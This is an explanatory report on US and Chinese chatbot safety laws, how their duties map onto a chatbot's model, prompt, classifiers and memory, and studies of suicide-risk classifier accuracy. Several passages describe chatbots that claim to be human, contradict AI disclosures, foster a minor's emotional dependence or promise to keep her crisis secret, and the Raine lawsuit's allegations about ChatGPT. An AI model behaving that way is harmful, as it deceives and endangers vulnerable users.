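# How chatbot safety laws shape model training and product safety engineering

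## What the laws require and which parts of a chatbot they reach

Chatbot safety laws are statutes on how conversational AI systems must behave toward the people who use them. In the United States, state legislatures pass these laws, and more than a dozen have done so since 2025. The laws mainly cover companion chatbots, which are programs that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over several sessions. The definition varies by state, and some definitions cover almost any chatbot open to the public. The duties fall on the operator, the legal term for whoever makes a chatbot available to users in a state. An operator may have trained the underlying AI model itself, or it may rent a model from another company and add its own character and app.

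The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) opens with lawmakers' reasons for the bill. They acknowledged that companion chatbots may offer accessible emotional support, but worried that long, personal, emotionally adaptive conversations can influence what users believe and do. They also worried that minors in particular may lose sight of the difference between a person and a machine, come to depend on the chatbot, or have thoughts of self-harm reinforced.

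### From one state to twelve

Five states (California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine) passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). New York's was the first companion chatbot law to take effect, on November 5, 2025, according to AlgeriaTech (2026), a technology news site. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, followed on January 1, 2026.

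Then the numbers grew quickly. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, had found 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by late August, and a later version of Gluck and Fryc's tracker puts the year's total at nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Washington and Oregon enacted companion laws in March 2026 and Colorado did so in May. On September 1 three lawyers, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states. (The tracker lists fifteen, because it also includes New Hampshire, Maine, whose law contains only a disclosure duty, and Utah, whose law concerns mental-health chatbots.)

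California and New York, both already on the list, each enacted another statute within weeks. California's governor signed SB 1119, titled "Adam's Law", on September 10. New York's governor signed a second law on October 28, which bars a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks with a minor (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

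As of December 2026, companion chatbot laws are in force in New York (its first), California (SB 243) and Hawaii. Laws in Washington, Oregon and Colorado, along with New York's second, take effect on January 1, 2027. Laws in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island also take effect during 2027, and most of SB 1119 takes effect on July 1, 2027. Other measures are only proposals. Colorado's attorney general released draft rules in August, a Michigan bill has passed one chamber, and at the end of August three federal bills were pending in Congress, one of which had passed the House.

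Descriptions of earlier drafts of SB 1119 still circulate. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, the version that became law, but its summary still mentions an annual risk assessment and a yearly public report by the attorney general. The successive versions collected by CalMatters (2026) show that lawmakers dropped both from the bill.

As written, the final text also leaves California with fewer chatbot rules specific to minors in the first half of 2027 than it has now. Its first section deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors: the notice that they are talking to an AI, the reminder every three hours to take a break, and the measures against sexual material. That section has no delayed date, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. An operator with users across the country has little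 reason to remove these protections in the meantime, since Oregon's and Washington's rules for minors also begin on January 1.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. Washington's definition is similar but omits the social-needs test. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that such definitions may cover tutors and general assistants even when companionship is not their main purpose.

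The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. Because the bill joins these three features with "and", an operator could argue that a chatbot set not to remember earlier sessions is not an artificial intelligence companion under Oregon law.

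At the other end, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers any publicly accessible AI system that primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use similarly broad wording. New York's second law is about as broad, covering generative systems that provide "ongoing, adaptive responses" through a language interface. According to McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), technology firms have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

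### Four duties

All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues examined require operators to have a crisis-response protocol, which is a documented procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm, responding to it and referring the user to help. The protocol is usually a condition of doing business. California, for example, requires an operator to prevent its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains one. The detailed requirements vary by state. Washington requires "reasonable methods" of detection, includes eating disorders in what must be detected, and requires measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". Oregon requires "evidence-based methods for detecting input from the user", a link to the national 988 crisis line, and a further step if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the link. The act does not define that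 step, but the operator must design it with "clinical best practices and expertise". Gluck thinks this leaves open whether operators must take a more active role than handing out resources.

The second duty is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. For adults, California and Oregon require this only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Washington requires it in every case, at the start of the interaction and at least every three hours afterwards. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from "claiming to be human, including when asked", and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice.

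Protections for minors are the longest and fastest-changing part of most of these statutes. For minors, SB 243 contained only the three duties that SB 1119 now deletes. Washington's act, a few months later, barred a list of "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including imitating a romantic partner and acting hurt or abandoned when a minor wants to end the conversation. SB 1119 lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. These include claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and flattering out of proportion to the context. It also sets defaults that only a parent can change: no memory carried between conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day.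 Operators must either determine users' ages by set methods or give everyone a child's protections.

The fourth duty is to report on these measures. Most of the reporting rules require a description of the protocol and a count of crisis referrals. California operators must send both to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, Oregon's must publish them yearly, and Washington's must post them on their websites and in their apps. A count of referrals is weak evidence of safety by itself, because it leaves out users the system missed and rises both when more users are in distress and when the system flags more users who are not. SB 1119 goes further by requiring a documented risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and later an independent audit. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 2029.

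The table compares four states' laws. The Colorado column follows the Colorado General Assembly summary, with the reminder interval from Gluck and Fryc and the escalation rule from Tobey and colleagues.

| | California | Oregon | Washington | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 (SB 243); July 2027 (most of SB 1119) | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| AI disclosure to all users | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it human | Always, at the start and every three hours | Yes, every three hours |
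| Crisis response | Protocol with referral to a crisis service | Evidence-based detection, 988 link, further clinical step | Reasonable detection, including eating disorders; referral | Protocol with escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| Rules for minors apply when | Operator knows (SB 243); operator determines age or protects everyone (SB 1119) | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Operator knows, or product is directed to minors | Operator knows; it must also estimate age |
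| Reporting | Yearly to the state from July 2027; audits under SB 1119 | Yearly public report | Protocol and referral count on website and in app | Yearly to the attorney general |

### The layers of a chatbot

A user sees one conversation partner. Behind it sit several separate components, and engineers can change each of them without touching the others.

The bottom layer is the model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company can first influence the model's behaviour by choosing that training data. In the next stage, post-training, people or other programs supply examples and feedback that shape how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding replies that stay calm with a distressed user. Both stages change the model itself, but neither can guarantee what it will say in a given reply, because it generates each one afresh.

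The system prompt is the layer above the model, a set of instructions that the company or a character's creator places before the conversation. It can be one line about tone or several pages of rules. On companion apps, it usually defines the persona, the character the chatbot presents. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes, while a new round of post-training can take weeks, so companies often edit the prompt first when a rule changes.

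A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that assigns a message or conversation to a category such as "possible suicide risk". An input classifier checks what the user writes, and an output classifier checks a draft reply before the user sees it. Memory is a store of facts from earlier conversations, which the system copies into the text the model reads. The interface is the app with its banners, timers, buttons and links. Human review means that staff look at the conversations the software has flagged.

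### One message through the layers

Suppose it is the autumn of 2027 and SB 1119 is fully in operation. A fifteen-year-old in California has been talking for fifty minutes to a character on a companion app. She writes that she can't see the point of being here any more, and asks the character not to let her mother find out.

Before the child typed her message, the interface already had her age bracket and was tracking her time for the session and the day. Her session will end in ten minutes unless a parent has changed the defaults. The one-hour limit has no exception for a child in crisis, so the product team has to decide beforehand whether she will see a locked screen at minute sixty or one from which she can still call for help.

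Her message then reaches the input classifier. It contains no word like "suicide", so a simple keyword filter would let it through. A trained classifier gives it a score, and the operator has chosen in advance the threshold that triggers an alarm. California's referral duty begins when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation. Whether her sentence does so is a legal question in court, but in the running product it depends on that threshold. Oregon's statute would cover this layer explicitly, because it refers to detecting the user's input. If the classifier raises an alarm, ordinary software can display a crisis line. Oregon requires a further step if the user persists, so the system must also keep a record across turns (a turn is one message and its reply) that it has already made a referral.

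Next the server assembles the text that the model will read, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new message, and anything stored in memory about her. Memory should hold little by default, because SB 1119 turns it off between conversations for children. The law exempts "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", however, so the operator may keep a note that she spoke like this last week. New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is stricter. It forbids using what a minor has disclosed about her health or personal life "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session", and has no safety exception to that clause. It also bars unprompted emotional questions. Read literally, the law would prevent a chatbot from asking her the next morning whether she felt better, though the crisis protocol under the state's first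 law still applies and the attorney general may clarify the point by rule.

An ordinary reply from a chatbot playing a sympathetic character could break several of SB 1119's rules in three sentences. If the chatbot promises to keep a user's secret, it may be discouraging her from telling an appropriate adult. If it says it understands her as nobody else does, it claims a special relationship, which the law also lists. If it offers to be there whenever she needs comfort, it comes close to encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. None of these sentences mentions self-harm, and a filter that looks only for dangerous instructions would miss them all. Developers have to prevent such replies mainly through post-training and the system prompt, which is harder when the character's author has written it to be devoted and discreet.

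An output classifier is the last check on the draft reply. It can block the reply, have the model generate another, or substitute fixed text the company wrote in advance. Washington's duty to prevent content that describes how to commit self-harm suits this layer well, because a classifier can recognise such a passage with little context from the conversation. It is harder for a classifier to recognise excessive warmth toward this particular girl at this point in the conversation.

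The last layer is human review. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat", SB 1119 requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. It may notify the parent only if the notice would not endanger the child. It must also tell the child when it notifies the parent, which in this case means telling her that what she asked for will not happen. The statute does not specify whether a person or a program makes the determination, while Washington's act expressly allows "automated or human-mediated" responses. Afterwards, the system adds one to its count of referrals. If it has notified a parent, the operator must keep the relevant record of the conversation for at least three years.

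### Duties for code and duties for the model

Some of what happened to that message was ordinary programming. An engineer can check a timer, a banner, a link to 988, a setting that disables notifications, a counter and a published web page like any other feature. Even these features require some decisions. SB 243 requires reminders during "continuing" interactions, and Gluck observes that nobody has defined how long a pause must be to reset the clock. Gluck also expects that some operators will find it simpler to give every user Washington's hourly notice for minors than to run different timers for different ages.

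Other duties govern what the model says. It must not claim to be human, act romantically toward a child, foster dependence, or encourage self-harm. Developers cannot simply switch these behaviours off in code. Training and prompting make them rarer, and filters catch some of the rest, but the system still breaks the rule in some share of relevant conversations, which is its failure rate.

Detecting distress lies in between. A program does this automatically, but it relies on statistical judgements, so it will sometimes miss distress and sometimes flag it where there is none.

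A single duty can also apply to both the product's code and the model. Washington's disclosure rule requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, which code can display, and it also requires that the model not contradict the notice. A company that displays every notice on time can still break the rule if the chatbot, playing a character, says the notice is a mistake.

Most legislatures seem to have understood that nobody can fully control a chatbot's behaviour. California, Oregon and Washington mainly require "reasonable measures" to prevent forbidden output, and Colorado requires "technically feasible" ones. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is demanding for a system that composes its own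 sentences, because a determined tester can often draw out a bad reply.

New York's second law gives operators the least leeway. The New York State Senate text prohibits providing features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, with no reference to reasonable measures. An operator may offer those features only to users it has checked and found not to be minors, so an adult who skips the age check also gets the restricted version. The list includes outputs that suggest the chatbot is a real or fictional human character, which on its face rules out much role-play with teenagers. It also includes outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, which a literal reader might take to include "I think your second paragraph is stronger". Gluck told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined and raise the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness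 ends and prohibited behavior begins". This makes training examples hard to write, because the engineer must treat each output as either allowed or prohibited.

### China's rules and the question of training data

China moved from draft to binding rules on human-like AI services within a year. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China published the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15, as Economic Information Daily confirmed two weeks later in *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They give providers duties concerning emotional dependency, minors and addiction, and supplement China's existing AI rules.

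The December 2025 draft regulated model training directly. It required training data to be lawful, traceable, "value-aligned" and protected against tampering, and it required providers to assess the safety of synthetic data, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Providers generally could not train on users' conversations without separate consent, and the conditions for minors were stricter. Geopolitechs called the consent rule burdensome because nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on user data by default and let users opt out. The draft also required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user expressed an intention of suicide or self-harm, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

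The final measures still regulate data. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 16 as data governance and lists it as applying to AI development. It is less certain how much of the draft's wording on training data and human takeover survived, so the direct rules above are best attributed to the draft.

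American legislatures have mostly avoided regulating model training directly. The California, Oregon and Washington acts do not prescribe which texts a model should learn from or how post-training should proceed. A company that has to stop its chatbot from claiming to be human may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, filter the output, or do all of these, so long as the measures are reasonable. The statutes still affect training indirectly. SB 1119 counts any update that materially changes a chatbot's performance as a substantial modification, so a new round of post-training can trigger a fresh risk assessment. It also limits the use of a child's personal information to a few purposes, such as providing the service and protecting users, which probably restricts training on children's conversations even though the provision does not mention training. New York's second law affects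 training only after a violation, when the state's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm that a company has trained on it.

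## Accuracy studies of suicide and self-harm classifiers

Staff at a large service cannot read every message, so a crisis-response protocol begins with a classifier that assesses whether a user may be at risk. It may miss a person in danger or flag someone who is joking, writing a story or worrying about a friend. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both kinds of error and found accuracy ranging from almost perfect to little better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from the text the researchers used, because explicit statements are easier to classify than teenagers' actual writing.

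### How developers build a risk classifier

The work usually starts with a labelling scheme, a list of categories with rules for telling them apart. Developers need clinicians for this because it takes clinical judgement to decide, for example, whether a wish not to wake up counts as suicidal thinking or a mention of old scars counts as self-harm. The categories vary between teams. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorts crises into six categories, while *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses eight, including abuse, neglect, psychosis and eating-disorder behaviour. Other schemes grade severity. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) gives each simulated user one of four risk levels, from none to immediate, and separately sets how openly the user discloses that risk.

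Developers next need example messages and people to label them. Real crisis messages are private and hard to obtain, so developers often generate substitutes. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health-technology company Verily, had language models write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, and half were routine health questions about matters such as appointments, insurance or diet. Two clinicians independently labelled every message, then settled their few disagreements.

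A developer can use such labels to fine-tune a classifier, which means adjusting a model on the labelled examples until it reproduces the clinicians' decisions. Alternatively, a developer can prompt a general language model with the categories and written instructions. Verily's filter is a prompted model that first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then decides which kind.

Some products screen messages with two models in sequence. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A fast model flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms.

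After setting the alarm threshold, the developer decides what an alarm does. In Ash, a confirmed alarm displays a banner with crisis resources and puts the chatbot's replies under closer monitoring for up to five turns. A product can also set several thresholds, so that a moderate score displays a crisis line and a very high one brings in a human reviewer. More intrusive actions need higher thresholds because an unnecessary notice to a parent can do lasting damage at home, while an unnecessary banner only irritates the user for a moment.

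### Keywords, single messages and whole conversations

The simplest detector is a keyword filter. It takes little compute, and anyone can inspect its list of phrases, but it misses indirect statements and can't distinguish a threat from a figure of speech.

A simple keyword list can be more accurate than a more sophisticated method. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their own phones. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of them, and only 749 entries (0.44%) concerned suicide. A keyword list that the researchers had adapted to teenage language caught 86% of these, and 57% of its alarms were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, also caught 86%, but only 36% of its alarms were correct. The comparison somewhat favours the list,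 because the researchers had refined it on similar text and gave the model only a few examples. A newer or fine-tuned model might well reverse the result.

In that study, a flag counted as correct if the entry was about suicide, even if the writer was not suicidal. Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one of the study's groups and found that 53% were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own sincere, current and active wish or attempt to die. Roughly one flag in thirteen therefore pointed to what most people would call a crisis. Bloom and colleagues contrast the exaggeration in "missed the bus kms" with "thinking about kms" ("kms" stands for "kill myself"). When they asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere cases, it found 65% of them, but about two thirds of the entries it picked did not qualify.

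A classifier often needs more than the message itself to tell a joke from a confession. A message-level classifier processes one message at a time, which keeps it fast and limits how much private text it handles. A conversation-level classifier also processes the earlier turns. This takes more computation, but the classifier can then identify what "it" refers to in "I'm going to do it tonight".

One user of the chatbot Ash had invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages because they never mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly. The chatbot's model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. This fits the wider pattern in Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 Ash conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions with suicidal or self-harm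 content that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. Experiments on long conversations are needed to test whether a system can follow risk that builds gradually over many messages.

### Slang, fiction, other languages and eating disorders

Teenagers change their vocabulary partly to avoid filters. "Unalive" and "sewerslide" began as ways to write about suicide without using the word. Bloom and colleagues expect any detector for young people to need regular updates. In the Verily dataset, only 8.6% of crisis messages used slang or masked language, and 91% stated the risk outright.

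Fiction creates a different problem, which matters more on companion apps because users do so much role-play there. Bloom and colleagues needed separate labels for song lyrics and poems, for films and plays, and for video games, where "suicide mission" is an ordinary phrase. A filter that ignores everything inside a story will miss users who talk about themselves through a character, but one that treats all dark fiction as disclosure will keep interrupting people who are only writing.

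Most of the published evidence is in English. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages, and the teenage keyword list contains only English terms. A company can't assume that its classifier will be as accurate when users in California write in Spanish or Vietnamese, especially when they use slang. Researchers are building resources for other languages, such as *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark for judging suicide risk in Chinese group chats, where the meaning of a remark may depend on what other people have just written.

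Washington's law includes eating disorders, which are hard to detect with a list of keywords because everyday language about dieting, exercise and calories overlaps heavily with the language of illness. Stamatis and colleagues say that extending their audit to disordered eating would require new instructions for the model that screens conversations, new estimates of how common such cases are, and new checks by clinicians. Colorado's law is less clear about eating disorders. It defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, and in a July letter to the state's attorney general, Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked for guidance on whether operators should treat references to eating disorders as self-harm.

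### Why clinical scales do not transfer directly

Clinicians have standard instruments for assessing suicide risk, which a developer might want to build on. The best known is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. An interviewer asks whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. If they have thought about killing themselves, the interviewer asks whether they have considered a method, intend to act, or have worked out a plan. Other questions cover past attempts and preparations.

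The scale relies on people's answers to its questions. An interviewer can record a "no", but when a chat log doesn't mention a plan, it may only be because nobody asked. The questions also refer to a set period, while a message such as "I've felt like this forever" may not refer to any. Researchers validated the scale on people's actual answers, so their results don't validate a program's guesses about what those people would have answered.

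In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had four trained counsellors rate 100 complete counselling histories from a German crisis chat service for young people. The counsellors used the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, whose sixteen items include hopelessness, a suicide plan, a family history of suicide, widowhood and terminal illness. Their agreement, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.91 on whether a case was low risk but only 0.63 on whether it was high risk. They agreed perfectly on whether a user heard voices, but reached only 0.62 on hopelessness, which a rater has to infer.

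The language model in the experiment, Mixtral-8x7B, did far worse on the very-high-risk histories, identifying 31% of them with examples in its prompt and 6% without. In one case, its output included the user's confirmation of a suicide plan but still reported no current suicidal ideation. Mixtral dates from 2023, and current models would be less likely to make that mistake. The counsellors' disagreement is harder to fix through engineering, because a classifier's measured accuracy means little when the experts who supply the correct answers can't agree on them.

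### What the accuracy studies found

Verily's filter has the best published figures on a sizeable dataset. It reached 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity on the company's own messages, but these were an easy test. The two clinicians who labelled them agreed almost perfectly (0.99 on a similar agreement scale), the crises were mostly explicit, and the harmless messages were about health administration and advice rather than jokes, lyrics or grief. Nelson and colleagues then tested the filter on 794 messages from a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA had compiled. Sensitivity was still 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, so the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven.

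The same study tested OpenAI's general moderation model, which many developers use as a ready-made filter. It caught 41.9% of crises in the Verily data and 88.2% in the NVIDIA data. Nelson and colleagues expected some of that gap, because general filters do not cover all of Verily's categories. An operator should therefore check what a general filter's "self-harm" category includes before relying on the filter to comply with Washington's broader law.

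Small samples are another weakness. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested its crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts, ten of them harmless. The detector labelled every harmless post correctly but labelled about three of the thirty crisis posts "no crisis". It therefore leaned toward missing crises, although the paper describes it as leaning slightly toward false alarms. With so few posts, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

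Performance drops further when people are not writing about suicide directly. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested models on patients' narratives about themselves. The best model working without examples scored 0.731, meaning it would rank a patient at risk above one not at risk about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Depression was easier to detect from the same kind of text.

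| Study and system | Text | Who supplied the labels | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | Two clinicians | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Same filter | 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset | Two clinicians | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| Same study, OpenAI moderation model | 1,800 simulated messages | Two clinicians | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| Bloom and colleagues, keyword list | 171,468 phone entries | Trained raters | 86% | Above 98% |
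| Same study, GPT-4o mini | Same entries | Trained raters | 86% | Above 98% |
| Thomas and colleagues, Mixtral with examples | 100 crisis-chat histories, very high risk against the rest | Four counsellors | 31% | 92% |
| Stamatis and colleagues, audit model | 600 real Ash conversations | Clinicians who could not see the model's output | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |

The last row describes the language model that screened conversations for the audit. Its 100% sensitivity is based on only six cases, so the true figure could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues do not report a sensitivity for the classifier in the live product, but their counts give an upper limit for the cases that the audit model found. Both systems flagged 456 sessions, which clinicians did not review, and clinicians confirmed 80 more that the audit model had flagged and the live classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were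 genuine, the live classifier would have caught only 456 of 536 cases, or 85%.

### Rare cases and false alarms

The share of a classifier's alarms that are real, called its positive predictive value, depends on how common real cases are as well as on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. As a share of all users, true alarms equal the share of users at risk multiplied by the sensitivity, and false alarms equal the share not at risk multiplied by one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the true alarms divided by all alarms.

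Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flagged users are actually at risk, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of all users correctly.

Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The strict and loose settings below use invented but plausible pairs of sensitivity and specificity.

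| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | People missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Loose | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |

Going from the strict setting to the middle one finds 300 more people, with about 30 extra false alarms for each. Going from the middle setting to the loose one finds another 105, with about 380 extra false alarms for each. If an alarm only displays a crisis line, an operator could reasonably accept even the loose setting. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each alarm, the middle setting takes about 945 hours and the loose one nearly 4,300. Review time also limited Slingshot AI's audit. In September 2025, the company sent clinicians any session that the classifier had missed but the audit model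 had flagged in at least one of four runs. By December, it required flags in three of the four runs because the clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

The example also assumes one decision per user, but a message-level classifier evaluates every message. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, someone who sent fifty harmless messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors are probably not independent, since a person who jokes about dying tends to do it often, but a user's chance of getting a false alarm is still higher than the per-message specificity suggests.

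*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed people over time, algorithms for predicting suicide had 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and about 6% of their alarms were correct. In the general population, where the yearly suicide rate is around 0.01%, about 0.1% of alarms would be correct. Spittal and colleagues also warn that studies with equal numbers of cases and non-cases make alarms look far more reliable than they will be in practice. The Verily dataset has this design, so its developers projected the result to a setting where 2% of messages are crises, in which 72% of alarms would be correct. With the lower specificity from the NVIDIA data, the same calculation gives about 12%.

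Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. This conclusion applies only partly to chatbots. The algorithms they studied forecast deaths and hospital visits, mostly from health records, while a chatbot's classifier has the easier task of recognising what someone has just written. Offering a crisis line to the wrong person also doesn't deprive anyone else of it, unlike giving them a scarce hospital bed. Inaccuracy is a much stronger objection to costly or coercive responses, such as notifying a parent or sending the police. Adjusting the classifier's threshold also can't help people who never write about suicide, and Bloom and colleagues note that this silence may occur even in some acute episodes.

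### What "evidence-based methods" could mean

California's SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", while Oregon's act requires evidence-based methods for detecting it in what users write. California's requirement appears among the reporting duties, so it may govern how operators count cases for the state more than how the live product detects them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation".

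One reading excludes certain technologies. The law firm ZwillGen suggests in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. That is probably right for a hastily written list, but the teenage keyword list that Bloom and colleagues tested has better evidence than many language-model filters, so the type of technology is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Another reading would require a recognised clinical scale, but an operator could then cite the Columbia scale's long record without knowing how well its own software applies the scale to chat.

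The most defensible reading is that an operator must have tested its own system on text like what its users write and acted on the results. The test would need a sample that includes slang and jokes, labelled by clinicians. The operator would also have to count missed cases as well as alarms, and retest whenever the model or the users' language changes. The Future of Privacy Forum made a similar recommendation to Colorado, that operators document, test and update their processes for identifying risk, without claiming that software can determine with certainty who is suicidal. Under this reading, an operator whose only evidence is a vendor's 99% on simulated messages would have a weak case, since Verily's filter lost thirteen percentage points of specificity on a different dataset.

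### The privacy cost of scanning

To find the 1,350 people in the worked example, the system has to analyse the messages of all one million. It also wrongly labels 9,985 people as at risk of suicide, and even a wrong label is sensitive health information. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that detection duties encourage operators to keep chat logs and draw inferences about users' mental health, which conflicts with the privacy-law principle that companies should collect only the data they need. It has asked for clearer rules on which data operators may use to detect risk, how long they may keep the data, and what they may do with it afterwards.

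Better detection generally means less privacy. Classifiers that use the whole conversation are better placed to recognize a joke or a private code, but they process far more intimate text than a filter that checks one message and discards it. Testing also reduces privacy, because somebody has to read real conversations to learn what the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share data for research, and those people may differ from other users. The transcripts from that study have not been published, and *SuiChat-CN* makes its data available only to accredited research institutions. These restrictions protect users but make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

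Scanning can also make suicidal teenagers harder to identify. Bloom and colleagues note that teenagers who know someone is monitoring them may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts or move to a service with less monitoring. An operator can reduce the harm by discarding scores quickly, keeping them out of advertising and product analytics, and telling users plainly what triggers a human review.

### Alarms that lead nowhere

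Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the flagged messages increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. According to the family, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but it never stopped one.

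OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company said in its reply to the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can keep recommending a crisis line while a separate system keeps recording high scores that trigger no action.

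If the family's figures are right, a better classifier or a different threshold would have made little difference, because even a strict cutoff of 90% would have produced 23 alarms. The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation reporting that the moderation system is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm content. That figure is weak evidence that the system protects users, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.85% of users in the worked example.

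The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm. A protocol that responds only to the latest score would have done nothing, but a running count would still have shown months of warnings. Oregon's and Colorado's escalation rules already call for something like that count, although Future of Privacy Forum has asked Colorado to explain what "repeated or severe" signs are. An operator could send a conversation to a trained reviewer after the third score above 90%. By the family's figures, that rule would have sent his conversation to a reviewer before the last twenty such scores. It would also send reviewers the conversations of some people who write dark fiction.

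## What companies report about crisis responses in live products

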